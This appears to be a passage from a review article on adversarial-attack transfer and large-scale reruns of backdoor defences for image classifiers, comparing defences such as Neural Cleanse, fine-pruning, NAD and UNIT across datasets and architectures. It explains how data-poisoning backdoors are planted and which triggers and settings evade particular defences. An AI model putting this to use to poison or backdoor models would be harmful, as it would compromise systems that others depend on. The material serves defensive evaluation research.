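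That explains only part of the disagreement, since even the most robust of these surrogates did slightly better than the ordinary one. The size of the attack may explain the rest. Jiang and Chen, like Awad and colleagues, allowed changes of up to 16/255, whereas the two studies that found robust surrogates worse used 4/255 for ImageNet. An attacker limited to changes of 4/255 will struggle to find one that fools a surrogate built to withstand changes of that size.

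Jiang and Chen's main finding is that *input diversity*, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of an attack, can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Attack researchers usually leave it on because they expect it to help perturbations carry over. On ImageNet, it raised the average success of attacks built on an ordinary surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered that of attacks built on an adversarially trained one from 76.0% to 65.7%. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and almost vanished on CIFAR-100.

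Jiang and Chen suggest that the resizing may average out noise in an ordinary model's gradient, while a robust model has little noise to remove and the resizing only distorts its gradient. The resizing became a default in attacks that use ordinary models but weakened attacks that use robust ones. A defence's default settings can also do harm when applied to a different kind of model.

### Rerunning a poisoning procedure

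Huang and colleagues point out that a universal perturbation aimed at one class behaves much like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody has tampered with the training data. Tampering with the data removes most of the difficulty of attacking a new model, because training will make the model rely on the trigger and the attacker does not have to guess which features it uses.

Suppose an attacker stamps a yellow square on 500 of 50,000 training images and labels them all "bird". A network that ignores the square gets those 500 images wrong. During training, it can reduce these errors by memorising 500 separate exceptions or by linking the square to "bird", which is much simpler. Almost any network that learns well from labelled images will learn this link, whatever its architecture and whatever the other images show. For an attack such as BadNets, the attacker chooses only a trigger, a target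 label and a poisoning rate, none of which depends on how the victim's model works internally.

The procedure can still fail on a new dataset. Narcissus and AdvDoor use noise-like triggers, computed in advance to have features that a network associates with the target class. Both had little effect when Abad and colleagues tested them on MNIST, perhaps because the triggers imitate the textures of photographs and plain handwritten digits have little texture.

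Narcissus, a clean-label attack, could not reach the intended poisoning rate on ImageNet-1K even by poisoning every image in the target class. That class has about 1,300 of the 1.28 million training images, or 0.1%.

Whether an attack carries over can also depend on the model's architecture. BadNets failed to implant a backdoor in small vision transformers at a poisoning rate of 1%, one of the two rates that defence papers use most. An attacker may be able to fix this by poisoning more images, but this raises the risk that someone will notice. The failure can also mislead researchers, because a defence tested on such a model would show a low attack success rate even though there was no backdoor to remove.

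### How far is it true that attacks transfer?

Attacks on undefended models largely do carry over to new models and datasets. One pattern can fool many encoders on many datasets, and an attacker with a single public model can fool classifiers trained on data the attacker has never seen. However, the most striking results come from perturbations three to eight times larger than the standard limit for ImageNet.

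Attacks mostly don't carry over to adversarially trained models at the standard perturbation limits. The defence carried over better than the attacks did, withstanding perturbations from surrogate models not used in its training. Robust surrogates narrow this gap but don't close it, and a patch bypasses the defence entirely.

The basic procedure for backdoor attacks works in a wide range of settings, but particular triggers and poisoning rates do not. An attacker can train a trial model and change the trigger or the rate if the backdoor is missing. Rerunning a defence with its default settings involves no such adjustment.

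## What happens when backdoor defences are rerun in other settings?

Two research teams have rerun backdoor defences on a large scale, and both found that most methods' results vary widely between settings. Abad and colleagues covered more kinds of defence and harder datasets, and found that several defences cut clean accuracy to almost zero on ImageNet-1K. A year earlier, Dunnett and colleagues ran far more experiments on a narrower group of methods.

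### Sixteen defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues chose 16 defences with public, working code, favouring recent ones. About a fifth of the papers in their survey come without code, so the selection may over-represent well-engineered methods. They tested the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and WaNet, which warps an image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. Poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and some runs had no poisoning. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. In total, 2,798 runs succeeded, excluding timeouts and the runs of Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

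Even with no defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus had attack success rates (ASRs) below 6% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K, so the useful results on those datasets come from the other three attacks. The CIFAR-100 results cover all five, so a defence's ASR on CIFAR-100 is not quite comparable with its ASR on ImageNet-1K.

The table shows how six of the defences performed at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and networks. The top row averages Abad and colleagues' undefended results over all poisoning rates, and for ImageNet-1K it includes only the three attacks that worked.

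| Defence | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

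In proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training, then adds its trigger to every input so this backdoor overrides the attacker's. PDB was the best defence on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 99% and an average attack success rate below 10%, and it was still among the best on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K it did not finish within the ten-hour limit, so the test doesn't show whether PDB would remove a backdoor there given more time.

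Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images, then uses the copy to train the original. It did well on MNIST and had the best overall results on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it cut clean accuracy to 0.1%, which is what a network would get by assigning every image to the same one of the 1,000 classes.

This probably also explains NAD's odd ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K. If a network always gives one answer, its ASR is 100% when that answer is the attacker's target and 0% when it isn't. NAD's ASR was also 50% on networks that nobody had poisoned, so a surviving backdoor cannot explain it. A defence called Reback shows the same pattern. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1% throughout, and its average ASR was always 50%, 57.1% or 62.5%. These are 1/2, 4/7 and 5/8, the kind of simple fractions one would expect if every run scored either 0% or 100%.

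Metasift, by contrast, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where its average ASR was at most 1% on every architecture and its clean accuracy ranged from about 66% to 80%. It left the CIFAR-100 models unusable, but their accuracy was 12.6% even without poisoning, so the attacks did not cause the problem.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for picking out a small set of clean images from a poisoned dataset, which the defender then passes to another defence. Testing Metasift on its own therefore also tests whatever training follows the sifting. A network that learns CIFAR-100 from a small subset will be inaccurate, while one that starts from weights already trained on ImageNet has much less to learn. This difference might explain the reversal. If so, Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K would be a weaker guide to how it would perform on a large new dataset.

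The other three defences in the table failed in different ways. I-BAU looks for one perturbation that fools the model on many images, then trains the model to resist it. It halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and left almost none on ImageNet-1K. Trap and Replace is meant to confine the backdoor to one part of the network, which is then replaced. It kept the ASR fairly low on both datasets but lost most of its accuracy on ImageNet-1K. BadExpert, which screens inputs for triggers, preserved accuracy but stopped few attacks.

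Trying a defence on a clean model first does not always reveal such failures. ABL, which tries to isolate poisoned images early in training and then make the model unlearn them, left accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 69.7% when there was no poisoning, but cut it to 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate above zero.

### Architectures, triggers and repeated runs

Trap and Replace is the clearest example of a defence whose effectiveness depends on architecture. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-121, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 7% while keeping clean accuracy at about 63%. With ViT-B/16, the ASR fell only to about 51%. The two networks had similar ASRs before the defence was applied, at 75% and 77% as a simple average over the five attacks, so the difference lies in how well the defence worked.

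Abad and colleagues attribute this to tuning for convolutional networks. On MNIST, many other defences also kept accuracy high on the convolutional networks but lowered it substantially on the transformer, ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-1K, however, Metasift worked best with ViT-B/16, though it was also the most accurate network without a defence.

The type of trigger made little difference on MNIST but a large difference on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for simple triggers, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Their average ASRs were above 20%, mostly because of harder attacks such as Narcissus. The only defences that brought the ASR of Narcissus close to zero also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

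An older or simpler attack is not necessarily easier to stop. Most defence papers treat BadNets as the basic test, yet it kept an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against one defence, Incompatibility Clustering. Researchers who show that their method stops a sophisticated trigger still need to test it against simple ones.

More recently, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reran eight earlier defences alongside its own. The results show that a defence's performance can vary widely from one attack to another. The table gives the ASR for five of the eight earlier defences.

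| Defence | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 56.8% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| NAD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| ABL | 0.9% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| DBD | 0.2% | 99.7% | 75.6% |
| CBD | 0.6% | 40.4% | 99.1% |

ABL, DBD and CBD all act during training, and all three look like complete solutions when tested only against BadNets. NAD stopped all three attacks tested but lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points each time. The new method reduced the attack success rate to zero against the same attacks with much less loss of accuracy, but its developers ran the comparison in their own setup, so its generalisation gap will be unknown until someone else reruns it.

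Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at 0.5% poisoning on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Some of the gap between a published result and a rerun could therefore be due to chance. Averaging over many attacks, networks and poisoning rates smooths out this variation, so it does not explain the collapses on ImageNet-1K, but a ten-point difference in a single setting may be only noise.

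Abad and colleagues tested backdoor detectors separately, poisoning ten models for each combination of conditions and counting how many Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN caught. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on different networks but missed successful Narcissus ones, and on average they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. Unicorn could not run on MNIST without changes, because its code is written for colour images. The test as described includes only poisoned models, so a detector that flagged every model would have got a perfect score.

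### Sixteen ways to repair a trained model

Dunnett and colleagues studied only methods that use a small set of clean images to remove a backdoor from a trained model. They tested 16 such methods against eight attacks on three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), four architectures and three poisoning rates, for a total of 288 attack scenarios. For most methods they also varied the number of clean images, at 2, 10 or 100 per class, and repeated each test ten times with different images. In all, they carried out 122,236 runs. The four architectures (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large) are all convolutional, so the study did not test transformers.

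Dunnett and colleagues could not test every defence in every setting. The available version of I-BAU did not work with MobileNet. Neural Cleanse, which can repair models as well as detect backdoors, takes longer as the number of classes grows, so they ran it only on CIFAR-10.

They used the ordinary ASR together with two measures that take account of how accurate the model was before the repair. The *accuracy reduction ratio* is the share of its clean accuracy that the model loses:

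ARR = (A_before − A_after) / A_before,

where A is clean accuracy. The *recovery difference ratio* compares the original clean accuracy with R_after, the share of images with a trigger that the repaired model assigns to their true class:

RDR = (A_before − R_after) / A_before.

The ideal ARR and RDR are both zero. If a model's clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81% after a defence, and it then correctly classifies 63% of images with the trigger, its ARR is 0.10 and its RDR is 0.30. The RDR can be poor even if the ASR is zero, because a model that no longer misclassifies a stop sign with a Post-it as a speed limit sign might misclassify it as a yield sign instead.

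The ASR has no similar adjustment, which could make the defences look more effective than they are wherever an attack failed to implant a backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that several attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, sometimes failed in this way on EfficientNet-B3, a network that Dunnett and colleagues also used.

### Little improvement on methods from 2018

Dunnett and colleagues compared each newer method with one of two simple baselines, fine-pruning or fine-tuning. Fine-pruning, from 2018, deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images until accuracy has dropped by a set amount, then trains the model a little further on clean images. Fine-tuning does only the further training.

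None of the eight newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning across the medians for ASR, ARR and RDR, though four came close. Two others, AWN and RNP, were meant to improve on the earlier ANP but consistently did worse than it. These results are less bad for the newer methods than they sound, because fine-pruning also includes fine-tuning, while several of the newer methods only prune.

Of the six newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning on ASR and recovery, and both lost somewhat more clean accuracy. FT-SAM trains the model to stay accurate when its weights change slightly, which helps move it away from the solution that contains the backdoor. SAU looks for small changes to an image that fool the original model and the partly repaired one in the same way, then trains the model to resist them. These changes are more likely to resemble the trigger than ordinary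 adversarial examples are.

Fine-pruning and two of its successors, BNP and CLP, had a low median attack success rate but left a strong backdoor in a sizeable minority of cases. A defender with one model cannot average over 288 scenarios, so these failures matter more than the median.

The attack, the dataset and the number of clean images mattered most among the conditions that Dunnett and colleagues varied. The hardest attacks to remove were Blended and SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. BNP did well against the BPP attack but was the worst of the leading methods against Blended. Most methods' results against BadNets varied a lot, which surprised Dunnett and colleagues because defences are routinely tested against it.

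On harder datasets, most methods were worse at restoring the correct labels, and ANP, NPD, FT-SAM and SAU also left a higher attack success rate (ASR). Results also varied by architecture, although SAU was the most consistent method. CLP reduced accuracy much more on EfficientNet than on the other networks, while ANP and NPD left stronger backdoors in MobileNet. A method's results on one convolutional network therefore do not reliably predict its results even on other convolutional networks.

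Having fewer clean images hurt the fine-tuning methods much more than the pruning ones, because a network trained on very few images tends to memorise them and get worse at the rest of its task. Two images per class is 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on Tiny ImageNet. Most methods still did worse on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset, even though they had more data to repair the model.

Both large studies tested NAD and I-BAU, with fairly consistent results. NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning in Dunnett and colleagues' study, where the largest images were 64 × 64, and was among the best defences in Abad and colleagues' study except on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three measures in one study and cut the models' accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about half in the other.

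### Does the poisoning rate matter?

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences get weaker as the poisoning rate rises, whereas Dunnett and colleagues found that the rate made little difference to most methods. Both could be right, because Abad and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100 suggest that the effect depends on what the defence does. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after each defence.

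| Defence | Approach | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | finds suspicious images | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | finds suspicious images | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| Scale-Up | finds suspicious images | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| Metasift | finds clean images | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| NAD | changes the trained model | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
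| I-BAU | changes the trained model | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| PDB | changes the training | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | changes the training | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply for the four methods that sort images and stayed level or fell for the other four. Dunnett and colleagues tested only methods that change the trained model, so they would have seen little effect even with Abad and colleagues' wider range of rates. CBD, which changes the training, doesn't fit this division neatly, as its ASR rose from 30.4% to 46.0%, fell to 13.2% and rose again to 37.8%.

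The steep rises may also be due more to the attacks than to the defences. An undefended attack gets stronger as the attacker poisons more images, so the ASR would rise even if a defence did nothing. In tests by Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate both after Spectral Signatures and with no defence. They add that a filter misses more poisoned images when there are more of them.

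For several other methods, Wu and colleagues found that the ASR sometimes did the opposite and fell sharply when the poisoning rate went up. With ABL, the cause was which images it set aside to unlearn. ABL picks the images that the network learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned. Against a clean-label attack at 5% poisoning, all 500 images it set aside were clean, so it unlearned clean images instead of poisoned ones. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned.

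Fine-tuning also worked better at the higher poisoning rate. Before fine-tuning, the model backdoored at 5% poisoning correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, while the one at 10% classified only 92% correctly. Wu and colleagues think that the poorer fit left more for fine-tuning to correct, so it changed the network more and disrupted the backdoor.

Dunnett and colleagues report that they did not see such a strong effect, although they also tested poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. This may be because they pooled results from all attacks, datasets and networks, which could hide a sharp drop for one attack on one network. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,500 images, while Dunnett and colleagues used at most 1,000 on the same dataset. Opposing effects could also cancel out. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning spreads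 the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to prune without damaging accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues report one clear exception, FT-SAM. Its ASR changed markedly when the poisoning rate was lower, which fits the earlier finding.

A defence that passes a test at 10% poisoning could therefore fail at 1%, even though the attack is weaker. Methods that depend on a visible difference between poisoned and clean images may be worse at stopping an attacker who poisons very few images than one who poisons many.

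### Would tuning rescue these defences?

The main objection to these results is that the researchers didn't tune the defences, and a learning rate that suits a network trained on small photographs may ruin one trained on large ones. Abad and colleagues concede this but still consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice.

Dunnett and colleagues give the best reason for that choice. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR or the RDR, so they can't tell which settings remove the backdoor. Tuning also uses up clean images that the repair needs, and the defender may have very few.

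Some of these failures are easier for a defender to notice and correct than others. Any defender would notice that NAD had cut accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, and would try a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. Such results show that the default settings fail, but not whether gentler ones would remove the backdoor. Trap and Replace left an attack success rate of about 51% on ViT-B/16 but kept accuracy fairly high, so a defender would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Tuning for clean accuracy could even make matters worse, because the surest way to preserve accuracy is to leave the model unchanged, which also leaves the backdoor in place.

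A defender could avoid part of this problem by planting a backdoor in a trial model and tuning the defence until it removes that backdoor. This requires enough data and computing power to train the trial model, and it helps only if the real attack resembles the planted one. The results for DBD and CBD are discouraging, since a defender who had tested either one on BadNets would have wrongly expected it to work against SIG.

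There is also some evidence that tailoring a defence's settings to each dataset is not enough. For FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the network's final layer, Dunnett and colleagues set the main adjustable weight to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for GTSRB and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, but FST still did no better overall than plain fine-tuning. These values span a 200-fold range, so a defender's guess for a new dataset might be far off. SAU, by contrast, used the same weights on all three datasets and was one of the two methods that improved on plain fine-tuning.

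Tests with default settings therefore fairly measure how a defence performs when an engineer downloads and runs it, but they are a poor guide to the best it could do. For most of the defences that collapsed on ImageNet-1K, nobody knows how much better they would perform with tuned settings.

Both studies also made the defences' task easier by giving the defender images that were certain to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned images are mixed into that set. On GTSRB, I-BAU cut the ASR of a BadNets attack from 97.4% to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the ASR after the defence was 81.8%. Neural Cleanse was less affected, though 30 poisoned images raised the ASR after the defence from 18.8% to 62.7%. People who collect their images from the web could easily let in that many. Checking by eye would not reliably prevent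 this, since human inspectors in the same study were little better than chance at picking out clean images when the attacker had left the labels correct.

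## Why do backdoor defences fit the settings they were developed in?

Researchers usually begin work on a backdoor defence by training a few backdoored models, looking for something that sets them apart from clean ones, and building a method around it. The method can then depend on a pattern that other backdoors lack, a trigger of a certain size, settings that suit one network, or a large supply of clean images. The researchers may also have published whichever version happened to score best. Experiments support most of these explanations to some degree, but the last is largely a statistical inference.

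### A pattern seen in a few models

Fine-pruning, the 2018 baseline that most newer methods fail to beat, grew out of an observation by Gu and colleagues that some neurons in their backdoored network hardly respond to clean images but become active when the trigger appears. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses and a speech recogniser whose trigger was a noise pattern. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task only if it has spare capacity, so the backdoor should occupy neurons that the normal task leaves idle.

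The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks clean accuracy after each deletion.

Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger. The next ones remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls while clean accuracy holds steady. The last ones remove neurons needed for the normal task, so accuracy drops. When the researchers stopped at a 4% drop in accuracy, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

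Pruning works only if the neurons that carry the backdoor are less active on clean inputs than the neurons the normal task needs. An attacker could deliberately prevent this, so Liu and colleagues built an attack that puts the backdoor into the same neurons as the normal task. To counter it, they added the final training on clean images to their defence.

Fine-pruning can fail even if the attacker doesn't design a new attack. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained the sunglasses backdoor with other ordinary training settings, such as different learning rates, batch sizes and initial weights. (Garg had also worked on fine-pruning.) Some of the resulting networks had backdoor neurons that also responded to clean faces, and fine-pruning failed on those networks. In a wider comparison of nine backdoored networks, fine-pruning reduced the ASR of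 the sunglasses trigger only from 99.98% to 96.0%, and it brought the ASR below 20% for only one network.

This is good evidence that the idle neurons were a property of particular training runs, not of backdoors in general, because the trigger and the task stayed the same. It doesn't show how common the exceptions are, because Veldanda and Garg searched for them. They also don't say which training setting made the difference. But an attacker who trains the model before handing it over can run the same search, and needs only one network with a backdoor that survives.

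CLP, another pruning method, uses a measure of sensitivity that requires no images at all. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one channel of the layer's output. As Dunnett and colleagues explain, CLP arranges a filter's weights as a matrix and finds its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. A filter that reacts strongly to a small trigger ought to have a high value. Within each layer, CLP deletes the filters with values above

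mean + λ × standard deviation,

where the defender chooses λ. If a layer's values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, setting λ to 3 deletes every filter above 1.6.

The CLP paper showed that filters with high values also tended to change their output most when a trigger appeared. Dunnett and colleagues accept this but point out that most filters react to the trigger at least slightly, and that the filters don't form two separate groups. This leaves no natural place for the cut-off. A backdoor spread evenly over many filters might also raise the mean for the whole layer, and then no filter would stand out.

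The published evidence for such patterns is often thin. BNP, for example, relies on the input values of backdoor neurons forming two distinct clusters, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, but its developers illustrated this with a single filter. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, which introduced ANP, starts from the observation that altering a backdoored network's neurons disrupts it unusually easily and tends to make it predict the attacker's target label.

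Dunnett and colleagues conclude from their 288 attack scenarios that none of the patterns they reviewed is universal. This is a reasonable inference from the defences' uneven results, but they did not measure the patterns directly. A pruning method can fail because the pattern is absent, or because the pattern is present but the cut-off is wrong.

ABL relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues measured this directly and found it in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, but with BadNets the network sometimes learned the poisoned images more slowly. They suspect that the random changes made to images during training damage BadNets' small patch. ABL has still stopped BadNets in other tests, so an exception to the pattern doesn't always defeat the defence.

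### Do poisoned and clean images separate inside the network?

Many defences rely on a pattern in a network's *features*, the outputs of the neurons in a later layer. A backdoored network classifies a clean image of a bird by the bird's appearance and a poisoned image labelled "bird" by the trigger, so their features often form separate groups even though the images share a label. A defender who has the training data can look for the smaller group and remove it. Spectral Signatures, one of the methods that did badly at high poisoning rates, works roughly like this.

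In 2023 Qi and co-authors challenged this assumption with an attack called Adap-Blend. The attacker leaves the correct labels on some images that carry the trigger, which stops the network from relying on the trigger alone. The attacker also uses only part of the trigger during training and the full trigger afterwards. Both steps bring the features of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

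Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) reply in *UNIT* that poisoned and clean images still separate when one looks at individual neurons instead of a whole layer. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 11 different attacks, including Adap-Blend, and selected the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for poisoned images. In every backdoored network, these neurons responded much more strongly to poisoned images than to clean ones. The same procedure found no such difference in a clean network, which suggests that the difference was not created by the way the neurons were chosen.

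Their defence, UNIT, gives each neuron a ceiling and cuts any higher output down to it. A neuron that serves both the normal task and the backdoor can therefore stay in the network, whereas pruning would have to delete it or leave it alone. UNIT finds the ceilings in small steps:

1. It lowers the ceilings while trying to keep the error on clean images small.
2. It measures accuracy on a separate set of clean images.
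3. If accuracy has fallen by more than the defender allows, it halves the weight given to low ceilings. Otherwise it doubles that weight.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data, UNIT cut the average ASR of 14 attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. Adap-Blend was the hardest to stop, and its ASR fell from 82.8% to 15.0%. Cheng and colleagues also tried an attack designed against UNIT, in which training penalises any difference between a network's responses to clean and poisoned images. The measured difference shrank by a factor of more than 70, but UNIT still reduced the ASR to about 1%.

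UNIT was less effective against two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these attacks alter the neurons' outputs too subtly for UNIT to find a good ceiling. Looking at single neurons therefore deals with much of the problem that Adap-Blend exposed, but it relies on a new pattern that also has exceptions. Like the earlier patterns, this one first came from a single type of network trained on small photographs, although Cheng and colleagues later tested UNIT on other datasets and networks.

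### A defence built for small triggers

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues) depends more on the form of the trigger than on how the network represents it. It starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as "bird" normally takes a large change to each image. If the network has a backdoor with "bird" as its target, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

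The defender doesn't know the target, so Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that works for each class in turn. It represents a trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour from the pattern. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

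classification error for the chosen class + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The first term rewards triggers that work, and the second rewards small ones. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during optimisation to keep the trigger working on more than 99% of the images.

Once Neural Cleanse has a trigger for every class, it looks for one that is unusually small. It calculates the median trigger size, then the median distance of the triggers from that size. A trigger's *anomaly index* is its own distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

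Suppose Neural Cleanse finds triggers of sizes 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 for nine clean classes, and the tenth class is the attacker's target. If it finds a trigger of size 12 for the target, the median of the ten sizes is 69 and the median distance from it is 6.5. The anomaly index is 57 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or 5.9, and Neural Cleanse detects the backdoor. If the attacker uses a larger trigger and the search finds one of size 52, the index is only 1.8 and the model passes as clean.

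Wang and colleagues tested this weakness themselves. Most of their experiments used white squares covering about 1% of the image, and Neural Cleanse distinguished all six backdoored models from their clean versions. When they enlarged the square on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the method stopped detecting the backdoor beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on a dataset of 1,283 people's faces. It depends on how large a change the clean classes require, which Wang and colleagues expect to be larger when there are more classes. The same trigger could therefore be detectable on one dataset but not on another.

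The outlier test also needs most of the classes to be clean. When the researchers gave several classes in the traffic-sign network their own backdoors, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had one. The search still found the right triggers, but small triggers were no longer unusual enough to be outliers.

Veldanda and Garg tried triggers of other shapes. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of a Post-it note on a traffic sign from 99.8% to 12.4%, as expected for a small patch. For the sunglasses, the triggers it found had the wrong size, shape and colour, and the ASR after repair was still 38.1%. For a backdoor that required a yellow triangle and a red square together, the ASR stayed at 99.8%. In the last two cases, Veldanda and Garg had even told Neural Cleanse which class was the target.

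Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that reverse-engineering methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture.

Other defences make assumptions about what the trigger does instead of how it looks. STRIP overlays each incoming image with several clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, as it would if a trigger overrode everything else in the picture. Veldanda and Garg tested it on a backdoor that changes each handwritten digit to the next one up, so the prediction still depends on the original digit. STRIP let through 99.2% of the images with the trigger.

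These experiments are strong evidence that assumptions about triggers limit defences, but a defence may still fail when its assumption matches the attack. Nearly half of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed try to reconstruct the trigger. Some of these limit the total change to the image, which favours changing a few pixels a lot and should suit patches. Others limit the sum of the squared changes, which favours changing many pixels a little and should suit faint patterns. Dunnett and colleagues found no significant advantage for the first group against patches, and the second group often failed against Blended and SSBA, which both use faint patterns. However, Neural Cleanse was the only method they ran that limits the total change, and they ran it only on CIFAR-10, so this comparison is weak.

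### From 10 classes to 1,000

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On the face dataset with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, on one graphics processor. Searching a larger face recogniser, with 2,622 classes and 224 × 224-pixel images, could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. The table uses these two times per class to estimate running times for datasets with 10 and 1,000 classes.

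| Speed measured on | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller face recogniser (55 × 47 pixels) | 2.4 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Larger face recogniser (224 × 224 pixels) | 1.6 hours | 6.5 days |

Newer hardware would shorten all of these times but not change the hundredfold ratio between the columns. ImageNet-1K also has larger images than CIFAR-10 and is usually used with a larger network, so the true increase is more than a hundredfold.

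Wang and colleagues save time by first running only a few steps of the search for each class, which gives a rough idea of the trigger's size. They then finish the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random for comparison. This cut the time for the 1,283 faces from 5.2 hours to 1.3, but the early steps still have to cover every class.

Computing time grows much faster with the number of classes if the trigger works only on images from certain classes. The defender must then search every pair of original and target classes, which means 90 searches for 10 classes and 999,000 for 1,000. At 14.6 seconds each, 999,000 searches would take about 169 days. Wang and colleagues suggest that dividing the classes into groups would greatly reduce the time, but they left a detailed evaluation for later.

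### Settings that the defender cannot tune

Fine-pruning shows that a defender who cannot see the ASR can learn little from clean accuracy about whether the backdoor is gone. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR collapsed after they deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Accuracy was still close to its original level, so a defender would have seen almost no change in it before, during or after the backdoor's removal. Pruning until accuracy drops is a sensible response, but it again assumes that the backdoor's neurons are the idle ones.

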